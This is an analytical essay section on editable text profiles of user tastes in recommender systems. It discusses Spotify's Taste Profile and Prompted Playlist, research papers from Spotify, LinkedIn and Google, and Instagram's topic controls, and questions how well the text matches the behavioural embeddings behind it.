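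The dilemmas offer a partial test of this explanation, because participants who choose the more ethical action are already expressing an ideal. Feedback should therefore agree with choices more closely than it does on films, and should improve prediction more. This was true of the groups that could affirm or remove sentences but not of those that selected a level. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they were describing their actual or their ideal tastes, so the explanation remains uncertain.

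People can also be sincerely wrong about their reasons. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) finds that people wanted AI drafts mainly for emails that took more effort to write, but believed that urgency drove their decisions. They would presumably have endorsed a summary that gave urgency as the reason. The question used for the third hypothesis doesn't rule out such mistakes, because participants rated how accurate a prediction seemed without first making the choice themselves. Asking them to choose before they saw the prediction would have tested the system's accuracy directly.

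The accuracy measure could be too weak to detect a real improvement, because people don't always repeat their choices. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Answers to controversial cases changed about 10% to 18% of the time, while answers to cases on which nearly everyone agreed hardly changed. If 14% of answers are random reversals, no model can predict more than 86% of answers, and a true gain of 3 points will appear as 3 × (1 − 2 × 0.14), or about 2.2 points.

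This would shrink a gain but not remove it. The reported effect size for the film group with no gain implies a 95% confidence interval of about −2.1 to 0.7 points, so a gain as large as the other film group's 2.6 points is unlikely.

The gains may be limited more by how well the method uses accurate feedback. Wojtowicz and colleagues simulated participants whose tastes fitted the ten dimensions exactly and who reported them correctly about nine times in ten. At the settings used in the live film study, their feedback raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, to between 63% and 64%. This figure is rough because the simulation had 50 participants per group. But if such accurate feedback helps so little, the tiny gains from real participants at the same settings are weak evidence that they misreported their tastes.

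## What deployed products let users say and see

Participants in the experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues could choose from only 50 statements about themselves. Spotify and Instagram now let people type their tastes in their own words and read a description of what the system has inferred. Spotify's profiles cover millions of people, which is good evidence that text can work inside a recommender at scale. The companies have published much less about whether the text matches the numbers that also drive the recommendations.

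### Correcting a profile, or writing a playlist

In March 2026, Spotify announced an editable Taste Profile, at first for paying subscribers in New Zealand. According to TechRadar's *Spotify's Taste Profile must've been a victory*, adult subscribers in the United States got it on 23 September. The profile describes a person's listening across music, podcasts and audiobooks, and might mention that they are starting to explore 1990s alternative rock. Listeners change the profile by typing a comment, such as that they want less of a certain mood or are training for a marathon, but can't edit the text directly. A few minutes later, Spotify updates both the profile and the recommendations on their home page.

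However, comments don't work as strict rules. Spotify warns on its *Taste Profile* help page that the feature can't apply instructions such as "always show" or "never show", so TechRadar's suggestion that listeners could use it to remove entire genres seems optimistic. Listeners can also use an older control to address unwanted inferences without writing anything. They can exclude a song or playlist, such as white noise or children's music, and Spotify then gives less weight to past and future plays of it.

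In Spotify's other text feature, Prompted Playlist, the listener describes the music or podcasts they want, and Spotify assembles a playlist using the description, their listening history and current information about music. The Next Web (2026) calls this feature generative and Taste Profile corrective. According to Spotify's *Prompted Playlists*, the playlist can refresh daily or weekly, and the listener can edit the prompt at any time. The prompt thus works as a small text profile for one playlist.

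Platformer's *How a new AI tool fixed my single biggest problem with Spotify* describes how a journalist asked Prompted Playlist for songs they had played at least 20 times but not in the past two months. The result looked right, except that it included about half of an album the journalist had played almost every night for a year to fall asleep. A second prompt that ruled out repeated albums fixed this. Prompted Playlist can apparently follow some strict conditions that Taste Profile can't.

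Each song comes with a short note that Spotify says explains "exactly why" it is there. But in the second prompt, the journalist told the system not to mention play counts in the notes. Play counts were one of the two main criteria, so a note that follows this instruction leaves out part of the real reason. The notes may still describe the songs helpfully, but a listener can't rely on them as a record of how the system chose them.

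### From the text box to the recommendations

*Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a group at Spotify, describes in unusual detail how the profiles work. The system first summarises a person's behaviour, including their favourite artists and genres, the songs they have hidden and when in the week they listen. A language model then turns the summary into a profile with four parts, covering music, podcasts, audiobooks and listening habits. The listener's comment goes into the prompt separately, after a filter for relevance and safety, so the model can distinguish what the person said from what the system inferred.

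The comment therefore enters the system as text in a prompt, and the output is also text. Spotify stores the new profile and supplies it to language models and conventional recommenders. Fazelnia and colleagues don't explain exactly how the home page uses it. In their experiments, they either gave the profile to a language model or used a text encoder to convert it into a vector of 120 numbers.

They also don't explain how the system resolves a conflict, such as a request for jazz from someone who always skips it. They wrote roughly 50 difficult test cases, including contradictions like this, but don't report how the profiles handled them.

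A second representation of the listener comes from behaviour alone. In the talk *Personalization in the Era of LLMs*, Verma says that Spotify computes a user embedding every day for more than a billion people. To recommend the next podcast episode, the company inserts this embedding into a language model's prompt, and the model produces a short series of tokens that identifies an episode. ELM also inserted a user embedding into a prompt, but its model described the user in words. Verma reports that Spotify already uses this approach for podcasts and that it has improved internal metrics, but gives no figures.

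Verma also says that edits to a Taste Profile feed back into the generative model, but doesn't say whether they change the user embedding. If they don't, a vector based on the listener's old behaviour could still influence Spotify's recommendations after the listener corrects the text.

The language model writes the profile from the summary of behaviour, so the profile isn't a translation of the embedding either, and reading it doesn't show a listener what their embedding contains. Fazelnia and colleagues compared the two representations by finding each listener's five nearest neighbours according to the profile and according to the embedding. On average, the two lists had fewer than one person in common, and the correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.29. This doesn't show that the profiles are wrong, because two accurate descriptions of the same people could group them differently.

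Spotify's safeguards may add to the difference. Spotify instructs the language model to avoid sensitive inferences and checks the output for claims about protected characteristics, such as religion. These precautions are reasonable for text that people will see, but an embedding learned from someone's podcasts could still contain information that the profile is designed to leave out.

### What "more jazz" and "no electronic music" do

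Fazelnia and colleagues tested whether comments have the intended effect by adding requests such as "more jazz" to existing profiles, converting the new text into vectors and ranking tracks again. Across eight genres and moods, the average share of the top 20 tracks that fitted the request rose from 56% to 74%. The initial 56% is surprisingly high for an average over eight different requests, so the test may have counted matches generously or used a narrow selection of tracks. Requests for a situation, such as music for falling asleep, changed the recommendations more than requests for a genre or mood.

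The request "no electronic music" moved recommendations towards electronic music. The text encoder responded to "electronic music" and largely missed the "no", a weakness that Sheng and colleagues' method was also likely to have with dislikes. Fazelnia and colleagues conclude that negative requests need a filter or explicit reasoning. The deployed system might do somewhat better than the experiment, because a language model that reads the comment could write a profile that leaves out electronic music. Leaving a genre out would still express a dislike only weakly, since profiles also omit many genres that people have never tried.

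For positive requests, adding the comment to the end of the old profile increased the similarity between the recommendations and the request by 0.031, compared with 0.022 when a language model rewrote the profile. Yet the deployed system uses comments when it regenerates a profile, which resembles rewriting. Rewriting can keep the text short and readable, but it may weaken some of what the listener asked for.

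### How much a profile adds

Fazelnia and colleagues also compared the profile with the behavioural embedding on two tasks. In the first, a ranking model predicted which tracks people would play. Its score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the position of the right track. In the second, a language model ranked results in 10,000 search sessions.

| Information about the user | Future tracks, MRR | Search, gain in NDCG over no information |
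|---|---|---|
| Profile | 0.937 | +0.9% |
| Behavioural embedding | 0.956 | +1.7% |
| Both | 0.962 | +2.2% |

The embedding was better than the profile on both tasks, and the combination was best. The abstract attributes the 2.2% to profiles when combined with embeddings, but the baseline was a model that knew nothing about the user. Adding the profile to the embedding improved search by only about 0.5%. The combination predicted future tracks better than the embedding alone for about 30% of users. Many of the others may have had little room for improvement, because the right track was usually already ranked first (an MRR of 0.956).

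Another of their experiments included a control missing from the work on Amazon reviews. A language model ranked five tracks, one of which the person later played. With no profile, its MRR was 0.656. The person's own profile raised it to 0.776, and the profile of another person chosen at random lowered it to 0.477, close to the 0.457 expected from random order. So these profiles contain information specific to the person, and the language model uses it, unlike the recommender that Mamie and van den Bergh examined.

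But all of this information came from the person's listening. A profile that names someone's favourite artists makes it easy to spot another track by one of them, and the experiment didn't test whether people's own comments helped predict anything. Listeners didn't assess the profiles' accuracy either. Language models gave the published factuality scores, which reached 8.57 out of 10 while the prompt was being developed. Fazelnia and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test with real users whether steering makes anyone more satisfied.

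### Topic lists on Instagram and Threads

Instagram's Your Algorithm uses topics, whereas Spotify uses paragraphs. *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced the feature in December for Reels, the app's short videos. By June 2026, it also covered the main feed and the Explore page. Users see an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence their recommendations, and can type topics they want to see more or less of. Posts recommended because of one of these topics have a label such as "From Running".

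The label is useful because it connects a single recommendation to an entry the user can change. In its announcement, Instagram doesn't explain how a typed topic affects the ranking. Guo and colleagues' paper on Meta's editable interests provides part of the explanation. In their system, a typed interest is a vector query added to the recommender, so the user embedding doesn't have to change.

In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter tried the feature and found that recommendations seemed to adjust quickly to the changes they made, but Instagram labelled a skiing clip "snowboarding". A search by vector similarity could easily make that mistake, because skiing and snowboarding videos have a lot in common. A user who wanted snowboarding but disliked skiing would depend on the system to tell them apart.

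Meta's *User Control* also lists "Dear Algo", next to Your Algorithm, as a way for people to enter topics they want to see more or less of. Threads, Meta's text-based social network, has custom feeds, which show posts about selected topics or from selected people. The descriptions of these features don't explain how the ranking uses people's words. Users can at least easily check whether each post in a custom feed matches the selected topics or people.

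There seems to be no public independent audit of whether these text controls change what people see. Journalists' trials can't replace one, because someone who asks for snowboarding will probably also watch the first snowboarding clips that appear, and the recommender learns from that too. To separate the effect of the request from the effect of watching, an auditor would need pairs of accounts with the same history and the same later behaviour, where only one account in each pair had made the request.

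### Live tests of profiles that users don't write

Some platforms generate text about their users mainly for other models to read. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes short summaries of LinkedIn members, based on their profiles, job searches and other activity. One motive is easier maintenance. When engineers update the network that produces embeddings, the meaning of the numbers changes, and they may have to retrain every system that uses them, whereas any language model can still read a text summary.

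As in RLPF, a small language model writes the summaries and is rewarded when a larger one can use them to predict behaviour. Here, the larger model predicts which jobs the member will apply for, view or skip. Like Ju and colleagues, Arora and colleagues had to penalise length, which kept the summaries to around 150 tokens. They report improvements across several LinkedIn products, but these come from offline experiments.

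Google has gone further and tested such text on live traffic. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for a video platform with billions of users. The system groups the videos a person has watched by subject and gives a language model a few titles from each group. The model writes short descriptions of the person's interests and suggests related topics they might not have tried. This runs as a background job, and the new text is ready for the person's next visit.

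The text then limits which videos the recommender can choose from. In one version, the system keeps only videos related to the written interests and picks those closest to the person's user embedding. In randomised A/B tests on the live platform, Wang and colleagues found statistically significant increases in viewers' satisfaction and in how much they explored. Surveyed viewers were also largely satisfied with the accuracy of the descriptions.

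Live tests like these measure effects on real viewers, which offline tests on old records can't do. However, the system also introduced new topics, so some of the benefit may have come from variety rather than an accurate description of existing tastes. The viewers didn't write or correct the text, so the tests aren't evidence about stated preferences.

A successful live test also can't show that the text matches the embedding, because the two serve different purposes. Suppose the text says that a viewer likes bicycle touring, while the embedding reflects a habit of clicking on crash videos. The system could then recommend touring videos with crashes in them. The viewer might click on them and agree that the description is accurate, without ever reading that the system had also inferred an interest in crashes.
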